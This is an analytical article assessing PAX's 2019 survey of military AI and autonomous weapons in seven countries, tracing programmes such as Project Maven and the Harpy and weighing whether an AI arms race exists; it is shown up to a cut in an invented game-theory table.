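# PAX's "State of AI" (2019): a survey of military AI and autonomous weapons in seven countries

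## What is the report, and how was it made?

*State of AI*, by Frank Slijper, Alice Beck and Daan Kayser, is a survey of military artificial intelligence (AI) in seven countries: China, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Dutch peace organisation PAX published it in April 2019. Armed forces were investing in AI at the time, and weapons were performing more of the steps between finding a target and striking it. Slijper, Beck and Kayser saw this as the start of an arms race and wanted governments to agree on binding rules before machines began to choose whom to kill.

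### PAX and its project

PAX grew out of two church-based peace groups. The Dutch branch of Pax Christi, a Catholic movement, dates from 1948, and nine religious denominations set up the Inter-church Peace Council (IKV) in 1966. The two joined forces in 2006 and have used the name PAX since 2014. On ReliefWeb's page *PAX*, the organisation describes itself as the largest peace organisation in the Netherlands. An undated Anna Lindh Foundation entry lists 105 paid staff and about 15 million euros a year, from sources that include individual supporters, a lottery, the European Union and the Dutch foreign ministry. PAX has criticised the Dutch government despite receiving money from it, and its announcement of *State of AI* linked to an article headlined "Netherlands against measures to prevent killer robots".

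Slijper heads PAX's arms trade programme and has studied the weapons business for 25 years, according to OneWorld's profile *Frank Slijper*. Kayser leads PAX's work on autonomous weapons, according to Clingendael Spectator's profile *Daan Kayser*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, calls Kayser the lead author, but the report's colophon lists Slijper first.

*State of AI* is the first of four reports that PAX planned in a project to dissuade the private sector from contributing to lethal autonomous weapons. It covers states, and the others were to cover the technology sector, universities and research institutes, and arms producers. Arms companies had once developed weapons largely among themselves, but the expertise in AI was in technology firms and universities, where people could refuse to contribute. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for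 Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse video, after its employees protested. That year, more than 50 AI professors also called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean research university, over a joint centre with the arms maker Hanwha. They dropped the call when KAIST declared that it had no intention of developing killer robots. PAX asked companies to state openly what work they would refuse, as Clingendael Spectator's *Don't Be Evil* (2019) explains.

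This purpose shaped the contents. Much of the French chapter, for instance, concerns a new defence innovation agency and its dealings with civilian firms.

### The setting in spring 2019

PAX was, and still is, a leading member of Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons. Representatives of seven NGOs formed the coalition in New York on 19 October 2012 and launched it in London in April 2013, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). PAX calls itself a co-founder. The launch statement does not name the seven, but PAX, then called IKV Pax Christi, sat on the first steering committee of nine, so the claim seems fair. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots still listed PAX in *Steering Committee members* (2018), and PAX remains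 on the committee today. The coalition had 129 member organisations in late 2019 and now says it has more than 300, in over 70 countries.

PAX has a stake in the issue its survey covers. This affected which facts it looked for, but it isn't a reason to distrust the facts that have sources.

The campaign's main forum was the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon or hazard, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, as Moa Peldán Carlsson and Vincent Boulanin recount in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The talks began with three years of informal meetings, and a Group of Governmental Experts has led them since 2017. Despite its name,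 the group is open to any party to the convention, as well as to observer states, international organisations and NGOs.

The group can only make recommendations, not draft a law. Its mandate in 2019 was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The states parties decide at their annual meeting what the group may do next and for how many days. They decide by consensus rather than by vote, so one delegation can hold up all the others. In November 2018, for example, Russia tried to cut the next year's meetings from ten days to five, and after long deliberations the states settled on seven. The chair then added three days of informal sessions without interpretation, and France complained about those sessions.

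*State of AI* appeared between the group's March and August sessions of 2019, so it predates the eleven guiding principles that the states parties adopted that November. Two of these principles are that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The consensus rule is still in force. According to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the convention now has 128 parties, and nearly 100 countries had called for negotiations on a binding ban before the review conference of November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused the word "negotiate", and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead.

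### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

PAX defines a lethal autonomous weapon, popularly called a "killer robot", as one that can "select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control". Because the definition specifies "individual" targets, the choice to examine is which particular target to attack. For example, a commander who launches a missile that hunts for radars chooses the area and the type of target, but the missile selects the particular radar.

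PAX's *Killer Robots*, an undated booklet that Slijper and colleagues cite for background, says human control is "meaningful" only if an operator can weigh the legal and ethical questions, with enough information about the situation on the ground and enough time to decide. Having a human in the loop is a weaker condition. In Lang and Schott's *Who is afraid of the killer robots?*, people are "in the loop" when they alone can decide to use the weapon, "on the loop" when they can call it off, and out of the loop when the weapon is fully autonomous. An operator who gets two seconds and a blurred thermal image before pressing "approve" is in the loop but does not have meaningful control in PAX's sense.

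PAX leaves open how much control is enough, so the definition does not clearly settle which existing weapons meet it. Israel's Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It can search for enemy radar signals for up to nine hours and dive on the source automatically. PAX presents it as a precursor of killer robots but does not call it a killer robot.

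Some governments defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. France counted only weapons that operate with no human supervision from the moment of activation. The United Kingdom counted only systems that can understand "higher level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon in the survey would qualify under either definition, which makes it easy to treat the problem as a future one. Delegations in Geneva also disputed the word "control". The expert group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the insistence of the United States, which preferred "human judgement".

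*State of AI* spends one paragraph on the objections to autonomous weapons. It argues that handing the decision over life and death to a machine would be deeply unethical. The weapons would probably be unable to tell civilians from combatants, or to judge whether the harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain, as the laws of war require. It would be unclear who was responsible for an unlawful attack. Opposing systems might also interact in unforeseen ways, and start or escalate a war by accident. In the booklet, PAX adds that the weapons would be cheap to copy and would make it easier to go to war. None of these objections was new in 2019; PAX's *Deadly Decisions* (2014) had already listed eight objections.

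The legal objection is the easiest of these to challenge, because it partly depends on a prediction about what machines will be able to do. Russia and the United States argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons could apply force more precisely and so improve compliance with the law. PAX replies that people write the software, and that bugs and biases are common in it. The ethical objection, that machines should not decide who dies, would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

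### The slippery slope, and why autonomy is not the same as AI

Slijper and colleagues expect killer robots to emerge gradually, along a continuum from simple automation to full autonomy, with different functions of a weapon becoming autonomous at different speeds. PAX has little objection to machines that navigate, land or refuel on their own. It is concerned about machines that select and attack targets, and here Slijper and colleagues see a "slippery slope where the human role is gradually diminishing". Each step is small and looks acceptable next to the one before it, so they want states to draw a clear line in advance.

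Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that in 2019 states in the expert group generally agreed with the first half of this argument, that autonomy is a spectrum and that it is difficult to say where "semi-autonomous" ends and "fully autonomous" begins. To show the second half, that weapons are in fact moving towards full autonomy, one would need to compare successive versions of the same weapon and find less for the human to do in each. The survey mostly describes weapons at a single point in time. It does quote a manager at the Israeli arms company Rafael, who expected armies to move towards complete autonomy "in several steps". But the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, moved the other way. Its makers first designed it to fire automatically, then added a step of human approval because all their customers asked for safeguards.

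The title could also lead readers to confuse AI with autonomy. Autonomy is about what a weapon does without a person, while AI is a set of techniques, including machine learning, where software picks up patterns from data. A weapon can be highly autonomous with little or no AI. For example, it can home in on a radar signal using a sensor and a fixed rule. Slijper (2019), in *Slippery Slope*, PAX's later report on the arms industry, describes the American Patriot, which saw combat in the 1991 Gulf War, as one of the first air defence systems to introduce autonomy. The Israeli chapter of *State of AI* illustrates the difference within a single page. It cites the message of a 2018 industry conference that AI was still "in its infancy" and far from safe for critical missions, then describes weapons with considerable autonomy that Israel already deploys.

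A military can also use AI without making a weapon autonomous. Project Maven, for example, applied AI to hours of video but did not fire at anything. A defence ministry's AI budget is therefore a poor measure of how autonomous its weapons are. The distinction between AI and autonomy also matters for any treaty. India suggested to the expert group that the ability to learn should be a key characteristic of a lethal autonomous weapon. Costa Rica and Peru found this too restrictive, and such a definition would leave out a weapon like the Harpy.

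### How the authors gathered their evidence

Each country has a chapter of three to six pages, and the United States has the longest. The chapters follow a common plan: national AI policy, AI in the military, cooperation with companies and universities, and a box on the government's position at the UN. This makes comparison easy, though the boxes vary in quality. In the box on South Korea, "State of AI" says that the country made no statements at the expert meetings of April and August 2018, then describes concerns the country raised in 2018 but doesn't say where it raised them.

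PAX chose the seven countries on its own judgement, as "among those most heavily involved" in AI and its military uses. They are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council plus Israel and South Korea. "I couldn't think of anyone, any state we would have missed," Slijper told an interviewer, in an article reproduced in the blog post *Goodbye World* (2019), before conceding that there is always a number eight. Seven months later Slijper opened *Slippery Slope* with a country not on the list, Turkey, whose state-owned company STM expected its Kargu loitering munition to go into service along the Syrian border. Because PAX picked countries for their heavy involvement in military AI, the finding that all seven are engaged in it is little evidence about the rest of the world.

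The report draws all its evidence from public sources. Its more than 280 endnotes cite government strategies, statements at the UN, think-tank studies, newspapers, the defence press and weapons manufacturers. It relies on Google's machine translation for several Russian and Chinese documents, including the speech that opens the survey, in which Vladimir Putin says that whoever leads in AI will be "the lord of the world". "Currently" in the text means the first months of 2019. The download page, PAX's *The State of AI* (2020), gives the date 29 November 2020, but this is only the upload date.

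Slijper and colleagues say that the survey is not exhaustive and that, because much technical information is secret, PAX "does not draw conclusions from these perceived levels of autonomy and human control". They did not quite keep to this, since one of their main findings, that "increasing autonomy can be observed across all of these states", is a conclusion about levels of autonomy. Their evidence supports the more modest claim that ministries or manufacturers in all seven countries were announcing weapons with more autonomy.

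How far the sources can be trusted depends on the claim. A government's statement at the UN is its public position, so a quotation is enough to establish that position for that date. A strategy paper shows what a ministry announced. The Pentagon's pledge of 2 billion dollars over five years for AI research shows what it intended, but not whether it spent the money or got results. "State of AI" sometimes checks what followed an announcement. It notes that the Russian gunmaker Kalashnikov announced a combat module with a neural network in 2017, but that none seemed to be on the market by 2019.

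Much of the survey's information on individual weapons comes from manufacturers' claims, which are its weakest evidence. Slijper explains in *Slippery Slope* that arms companies for years treated "autonomous" as a selling point, and some applied the word to products that were merely automated. Once the public debate had started, many began to write "human in the loop" instead, so a change in wording does not necessarily mean that the weapon changed. Lockheed Martin called its LRASM anti-ship missile autonomous until 2014. The Pentagon maintains that the missile is only semi-autonomous, and how it selects targets is classified.

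Even an accurate specification would not show how much control people have over a weapon, because that depends on how the crew uses it. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot has a supervised and an unsupervised mode, and a description of the hardware cannot show which one the soldiers on the border are using.

The amount of public information also varies by country. Slijper notes that Western companies publish a good deal, while Chinese companies are particularly difficult to assess, as are Russian and South Korean ones to some extent. The chapter on China names only a handful of weapons, and this may be mainly because China publishes little about what it builds.

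## Which military AI programmes did it find, and what became of them?

In 2019, most of the programmes in the survey were research projects, prototypes or plans. Soldiers could already use a few of the weapons, mostly the oldest designs.

| Country | Main programmes in 2019 | Who drove them | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ATLAS (targeting for ground vehicles), CODE and OFFSET (teams of drones), Project Maven (video analysis), JEDI (cloud computing) | The Pentagon and its research agency DARPA, with technology firms, arms makers and universities | Maven has over 100,000 users and helps to find targets in war. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021. |
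| China | Blowfish A2 helicopter drone, CH-7 stealth drone | The Communist Party and the army, with state and private firms | Chinese firms had become more prominent makers of autonomous weapons by 2022. |
| Russia | Okhotnik heavy drone, Marker ground vehicle, KUB loitering munition | The defence ministry and the arms industry | Russia has used the KUB in Ukraine since 2022. It shot down one of its own Okhotniks there in 2024. |
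| United Kingdom | Taranis combat drone, drone swarms | The defence ministry, arms makers and universities | Taranis never entered service. |
| France | nEUROn combat drone | The procurement agency DGA and Dassault, with firms from five other countries | In 2024, France announced a combat drone that will draw on nEUROn. |
| Israel | Harpy, Mini Harpy and SkyStriker loitering munitions | The arms makers IAI and Elbit, with close ties to the army | Azerbaijan used SkyStrikers in its 2020 war with Armenia. |
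| South Korea | SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II sentry guns | Samsung Techwin (now part of Hanwha) and DoDAAM | The SGR-A1 had already gone out of service before the survey appeared. |

### How armed forces obtained AI

The survey covers suppliers as closely as weapons because PAX hoped that suppliers would refuse to help. The Pentagon opened an office in 2015 to win over Silicon Valley, and DARPA hired universities and start-ups. For example, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell worked on DARPA's OFFSET programme, which aimed to develop swarms of 250 or more drones and ground robots for missions in cities.

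China had gone furthest in joining civilian and military research. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", the army draws on civilian research, and a commission under President Xi Jinping has overseen the effort since 2017. Party committees inside technology companies check that the companies' work serves national goals, which leaves Chinese firms less room to refuse military work. Slijper and colleagues quote a judgement that there is "no sign" of ethics restraining Chinese academics, but they also report that two scholars at a Chinese military university argued for controls. Some researchers at Tencent and Baidu had signed a pledge that machines should never decide to take a life.

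In Russia the state led AI development, and technology sometimes moved from military to civilian use. In 2018 the state corporation Rostec set up a company to turn military software into civilian products. The British and French defence ministries funded joint projects between arms makers, universities and start-ups. Conscription also helped AI companies in Israel and South Korea. Many Israeli entrepreneurs learned about AI in the army, and South Korean engineers could spend most of their military service at a start-up.

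The survey offers less evidence for its claim that harmless projects can be "stepping stones" to military ones. Its example is a British-American competition in March 2019 to program swarms of drones to fight wildfires. The suspicion is reasonable because a military laboratory from each country ran the event, but Slijper and colleagues don't trace any of the resulting software into a weapon.

### Project Maven without Google, and with it again

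Google's exit from Project Maven was the best-known refusal of the period and a good test of PAX's hope that the private sector could hold back military AI. The Pentagon had started Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Slijper and colleagues noted that other firms, including Clarifai, Amazon and Microsoft, were still working on the project in 2019.

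The data company Palantir then took on a central role. In May 2024 it won a five-year contract to open the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Besides sorting video, the system now combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the American campaign against Iran began (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

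Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign, or about 340 a day, which is one every four minutes. Stanley was praising the system at a conference, and "helped" is vague. Many teams can work at once, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision. The total gives an idea of how many targets people had to judge, but doesn't show how often they rejected one.

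Maven is also becoming hard to remove. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a permanent programme, or "program of record", by the end of the fiscal year. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems, according to an official in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. The Marine Corps widened its access to Maven on 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

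Google has since returned to military work. In February 2025 it dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, fought the deal internally and then left, according to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer there, resigned over the company's military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

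The protests of 2018 therefore deprived the Pentagon of a supplier for some years, but they did not stop the programme. Refusals would stop it only if most of the capable firms refused together and kept refusing.

JEDI was a contract for one large cloud system to hold the US military's data. Slijper and colleagues expected Amazon to win it, but the Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It later divided a replacement contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

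Two other American programmes dealt more directly with weapons. CODE was software meant to let a group of drones find and engage targets together in contested airspace "with minimal supervision". ATLAS was meant to let the crews of ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than by hand. Like Maven, ATLAS would speed up the steps around a human decision, as a person would apparently still decide whether to fire.

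### Prototypes and cheap drones

Four of the survey's examples are large combat drones that used autonomy mostly for flying. Russia's Okhotnik was to take off, complete its mission and land by itself, but a person had to approve any use of weapons. Britain's Taranis could navigate and search for targets within set limits, and a pilot on the ground could take over. The French-led nEUROn could fly on its own for more than three hours. Slijper and colleagues don't explain how China's CH-7 would choose a target. These aircraft are therefore weak evidence that people are losing control over the use of force.

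Taranis and nEUROn were demonstrator drones, which their makers built to learn from. France said in October 2024 that it would use the lessons of nEUROn to develop a drone to accompany its Rafale fighters in the 2030s. Russia's Okhotnik drone first flew in August 2019. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it.

The state foundation behind the Marker, a Russian ground robot, described the development of combat robots as a path towards more autonomy, with "a gradual reduction in the role of the operator". The foundation's official goal was therefore almost exactly the slippery slope that PAX describes, though the statement doesn't show that Russia had achieved it.

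Smaller, cheaper drones became important sooner. The Chinese company Ziyan advertised its Blowfish A2 as able to carry out "targeted precision strikes" autonomously, and Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were reportedly considering buying it. Kalashnikov's KUB can fly for up to half an hour with a three-kilogram charge. Its operator enters the target's coordinates or gives it an image. One commentator thought this meant the KUB could search for any vehicle resembling a picture, but the maker's description could equally mean that the operator points to a target on a screen. Russia began using the KUB in Ukraine in 2022, but its use there has not shown which reading is right.

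### Harpy: an old weapon with little AI

Slijper and colleagues call the Harpy and the SkyStriker the "most striking examples" of increasing autonomy. The Harpy does attack without human approval, but it is a Cold War design, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that PAX used as a source. In 1982, Israel destroyed many air defences in Lebanon with decoy drones and missiles that home in on radar. It then combined the two in a drone that could wait for a radar to switch on, and the first weapons of this kind date from the late 1980s and early 1990s.

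An attack takes four steps:

1. The crew programs an area and launches the weapon.
2. The weapon flies there by satellite navigation or along a fixed route.
3. It turns on a seeker that listens for radar signals, and it may use rules written in advance to rank what it finds.
4. It dives at the highest-ranking target, or goes on to a secondary one if the first kind is missing.

The Harpy doesn't need machine learning to find its targets, because radars emit a signal it can detect. Telling a soldier from a farmer is far harder. The Harpy is therefore strong evidence that machines can already select individual targets, but very weak evidence of progress in AI.

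The Harpy's later history is also evidence against the claim that the human role keeps shrinking. Its successors, Israel's Harop and Harpy NG, added a mode in which an operator watches the target and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used this mode in 2016, when its Harops hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. According to IAI, the operator of the 2019 Mini Harpy can also stop an attack at any stage.

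Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all worked on loitering weapons that could attack by themselves, but later cancelled the projects. Cost, technical problems and controversy over letting a machine choose targets all contributed. In 2017 SIPRI found only four such weapons in operation, all from Israel.

Newer models give people more opportunity to intervene, but the Harop and the Harpy NG kept their fully autonomous mode, mainly for attacks on air defences. Israel has exported the Harpy and similar weapons to many countries, so more armies own weapons that don't require human intervention.

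The SkyStriker is a weaker example of an autonomous weapon than the Harpy. Elbit calls it "fully autonomous" but also says that it strikes "operator-designated targets", so a person chooses the target and the drone carries out the attack.

### The sentry guns

The Super aEgis II is a gun turret that can detect a person about three kilometres away by day and just over two by night. The original design was fully automatic, and the turret would find an intruder, warn them by loudspeaker and fire. Customers asked for safeguards, so an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate command to shoot.

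Slijper and colleagues write that DoDAAM's gun "will not fire without first receiving an OK from a human", but this is true of only one setting. According to SIPRI, DoDAAM kept two others, one in which a person supervises and can intervene, and one in which the gun acts without supervision. The company said that every customer had chosen the setting that requires human approval.

The case shows that armies do not always want as much autonomy as engineers can offer. An officer guarding an airbase has good reason to distrust a gun that might shoot the base's own staff. But the safeguard is a setting the customer chooses, and a user who came under heavy attack or ran short of operators could change it without buying a new weapon. This makes PAX's fear about gradual change more plausible than the product's history alone would suggest.

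The survey is least reliable on the other South Korean gun, the SGR-A1. It states that the SGR-A1 has operated in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas and has "been used in Afghanistan and Iraq". For the second claim it cites SIPRI, which says only that the army deployed the gun in those countries "on an experimental basis". On the same page, SIPRI says that the SGR-A1 had been retired by 2017 and that South Korea had never fielded it in the zone, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. However, the army placed armed robots at a guard post on the zone's southern side for a trial in July 2010, according to Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010). The gun was probably tested in or beside the zone but not put into regular service there.

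The survey also states as fact that the SGR-A1 has an unsupervised mode, in which it fires without further human involvement. The mode may have existed, but nobody has shown that it did, and the evidence Velez-Green (2015) sets out in *The South Korean Sentry* conflicts. A study for the US Office of Naval Research and several news reports said the gun had an autonomous function. Samsung denied this. In 2007 the company said that a person had to turn a key before firing, and in 2010 a spokesperson said that the robots "cannot automatically fire". But Samsung had a motive for its denial, because it was getting bad press about killer robots. Velez-Green also cites the project leader's remark that a human "should" make the final decision, and infers that the robot must be able to make it, but that one word is weak evidence. SIPRI sided with Samsung and reported that the gun could only alert an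 operator.

### What the survey missed

The British chapter gives more space to Taranis, which never entered service, than to any other weapon. It leaves out the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that British forces already had and that fits PAX's concerns better than anything in the chapter. A crew can assign the missile an area rather than a particular target. It then searches for armoured vehicles, rejects cars and buses, and attacks without further approval. In 2017, SIPRI described it as the only operational guided missile that could select its own targets.

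SIPRI had also listed Turkey, Iran and Poland as developers of loitering weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reported that producers from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe had gained a greater presence in a field that the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel once led. Turkey's Kargu became the most famous case. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating fighters the year before. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a Kargu had done so on that occasion or had killed anybody.

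The war in Ukraine gave both sides a practical reason to want autonomy, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Software can now track a target and steer the drone over the last stretch of its flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, calls autonomous weapons "a battlefield reality" because of this war, though a pilot usually still picks the target before this kind of software takes over.

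"State of AI" covers Israel, where the use of military AI that later drew the most criticism was Lavender, a system that is not itself a weapon. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that people approved the names with little checking, and one recalled spending about 20 seconds on each. The army denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a human was involved in every strike but did not exercise meaningful control in PAX's sense.

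## Does the evidence show an AI arms race?

Slijper and colleagues found "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race". The signs were national programmes for military AI, rising state investment in it, and increasing warnings from officials against falling behind. East-West Digital News reported in *AI arms race is starting, states and private companies should stop it* that PAX also described the race as "in its infancy".

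### A test from political science

Political scientists usually mean something narrower by "arms race" than competition between armed forces. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies a definition that Michael Wallace published in 1979. It has four conditions:

- Two or more countries increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time.
- Military rivalry causes the increase, rather than domestic pressures.
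- The countries' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, he said, it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for an unusually fast build-up.

The national programmes are weak evidence by this standard. A country can modernise its forces with a rival in mind without being in an arms race. Some motives in the survey were also domestic. British forces, for example, wanted robots so that fewer people could do more. The seven countries also include close allies, such as France and the United Kingdom. The United States and China are the most likely to be in a race, and Scharre accepts that they arguably meet the last two conditions.

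Officials' statements about falling behind are better evidence, because they concern motive. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, warned that the country would be "too far behind" if it waited for a "Sputnik moment". A Chinese general, Ding Xiangrong, reportedly wanted to use new technology to narrow the gap with the leading military powers. But officials who want money have a reason to exaggerate a threat, and some rejected the idea of a race. In 2018 a Chinese government research academy urged Beijing to avoid one. That year Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States was "not yet in it" and argued that it should therefore spend more.

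### What the money was for

Investment matters most under Wallace's definition, but the survey offers little evidence of military investment because most of the large sums it reports are for civilian AI.

| Country | Sum in the survey | Purpose | Military? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2 billion over five years | AI research at DARPA | Yes |
| United States | $72 million over five years | Army AI work with Carnegie Mellon University | Yes |
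| United Kingdom | Up to £0.95 billion | Support for the national AI sector | No |
| United Kingdom | More than £20 million | AI-related research by the defence ministry's laboratory | Yes |
| France | €1.5 billion up to 2022 | National AI research, start-ups and data | Mostly no |
| France | €1 billion a year by 2022 | Defence innovation of all kinds | Yes, but not only AI |
| South Korea | $2 billion by 2020 | National AI research and development | Mostly no |

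The survey gives no total for military AI spending in China, Russia or Israel. It also doesn't give any country's spending for two successive years, so it cannot show that spending was rising. In their conclusions, Slijper and colleagues support the claim with one figure, DARPA's $2 billion.

*State of AI* calls this the largest investment to date in AI "for US weaponry", which echoes a headline in The Verge. But in September 2018 DARPA described it as a multi-year investment in "new and existing programs". Its aims included making AI more reliable, getting it to explain its conclusions, and speeding up the vetting of people for security clearances. So some of the money wasn't new and much of it wasn't for weapons.

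The sum was also small, at about $400 million a year. Scharre cites an independent estimate that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020. PAX's main figure therefore covered less than a tenth of probable US spending, and it did not show how fast the total was growing.

### What the critics reject, and what they accept

Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in the same month as PAX's report that "arms race" was the wrong frame. Roff said that countries compete over AI in every part of their economies, which "is not really an arms race", and that treating this competition as a military contest could lead to policies that make conflict more likely (quoted in Mecklin, 2019, *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*).

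This is a good objection to counting a French or South Korean plan for civilian AI as a sign of an arms race, but a weaker one to counting the military programmes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars tend to reject the term for AI as a whole but agree that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were concerned that talk of an AI race could lead people to believe they are in one and cut corners on safety, even if no race exists. But they thought the talk also reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's aim of leading the world in AI.

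Talk of a race has since become a common argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes American officials and companies using it this way, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation". PAX instead urged states to ask how to prevent a race rather than how to win it, but a government that believes a race has begun may well decide to hurry.

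Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is more awkward for PAX, because Slijper and colleagues quote him in support. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre wrote that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seemed to be the assumption that others might, which could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". This supports PAX's point about mutual fear, but Scharre did not write there that a race had begun. In an April 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article, excerpted by CNAS (2019), he called the idea of an AI arms race mistaken. He wrote that the real danger was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

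His 2021 article rejects the term mainly because the estimated 5 billion dollars in AI spending was only about 0.7% of the American defence budget. That share matters because Wallace's test concerns growth in a country's whole military budget. AI spending could grow very fast, but even doubling it in a year would raise the total by just 0.7%, which is too little to turn normal growth into an arms race. By this reasoning, though, a cheap weapon could never cause an arms race, however much it changed war.

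Samuel Huntington's older work on arms races allows for this by distinguishing the introduction of a new form of force from the expansion of an existing one, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The dreadnought battleship was a qualitative change, while Britain and Germany's contest to build more of them was quantitative. Wallace's test could miss the introduction of the dreadnought, though it would detect the contest that followed.

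Scharre accepts much of the rest of PAX's case. He describes a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Each state might automate more of its forces just to keep up, until battles move too fast for people to control. He even calls this an "arms race in speed", using the term as biologists do for predators and prey. But he wants the United States to keep competing, while testing its systems properly, encouraging rivals to do the same, and avoiding claims of an "AI arms race".

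### Would anybody win?

Slijper and colleagues argue that a race would probably have no winner, because autonomous weapons would spread widely once somebody had developed them and any advantage would be "temporary and limited". They add that a race would leave states little time to consider the long-term effects, make war more likely, and use up money that could have paid for schools and hospitals.

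The prediction about spread has held up well for cheap drones. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues write in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that the Harpy was the main loitering munition in operation until about 2015. They count at least 24 models in 16 countries since then. Russia's Lancet tracks its targets with a computer module from the American company Nvidia, which suggests that commercial technology can easily end up in weapons.

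Other kinds of military AI may spread more slowly. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that the speed depends on how easily armed forces can adapt commercial AI. If adapting it is difficult, powers such as the United States and China could keep an advantage for longer. A system as large as Maven is probably harder to copy than a drone.

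Even a temporary advantage can be worth having, because it may last long enough to win a war. Some people in Washington also came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, would gain lasting dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the influence of this idea. It goes far beyond the weapons PAX surveyed, but a government that believes it will not accept that nobody can win the race.

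Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that the risk of war could rise because governments would face less political backlash for attacking if they lost machines instead of soldiers. Wars could then become more frequent even if each one killed fewer people. This is plausible but still a prediction, and PAX offers no evidence for its own version of the claim.

### When fear leads to haste

Each state may fear losing the race even if no state wins it. This is the best reply to the critics, because fear can lead states to lower their safety standards even while their spending stays modest.

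Armed forces cut testing under pressure. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers were behind schedule and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, but fear of a foreign rival could create the same pressure.

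A simple example shows when promises could prevent such haste. States A and B each choose whether to test a new weapon fully or rush it into service. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. *T* is what a state gains if it alone rushes.

| Invented payoffs | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 0, B: *T* |
| A rushes | A: *T*, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

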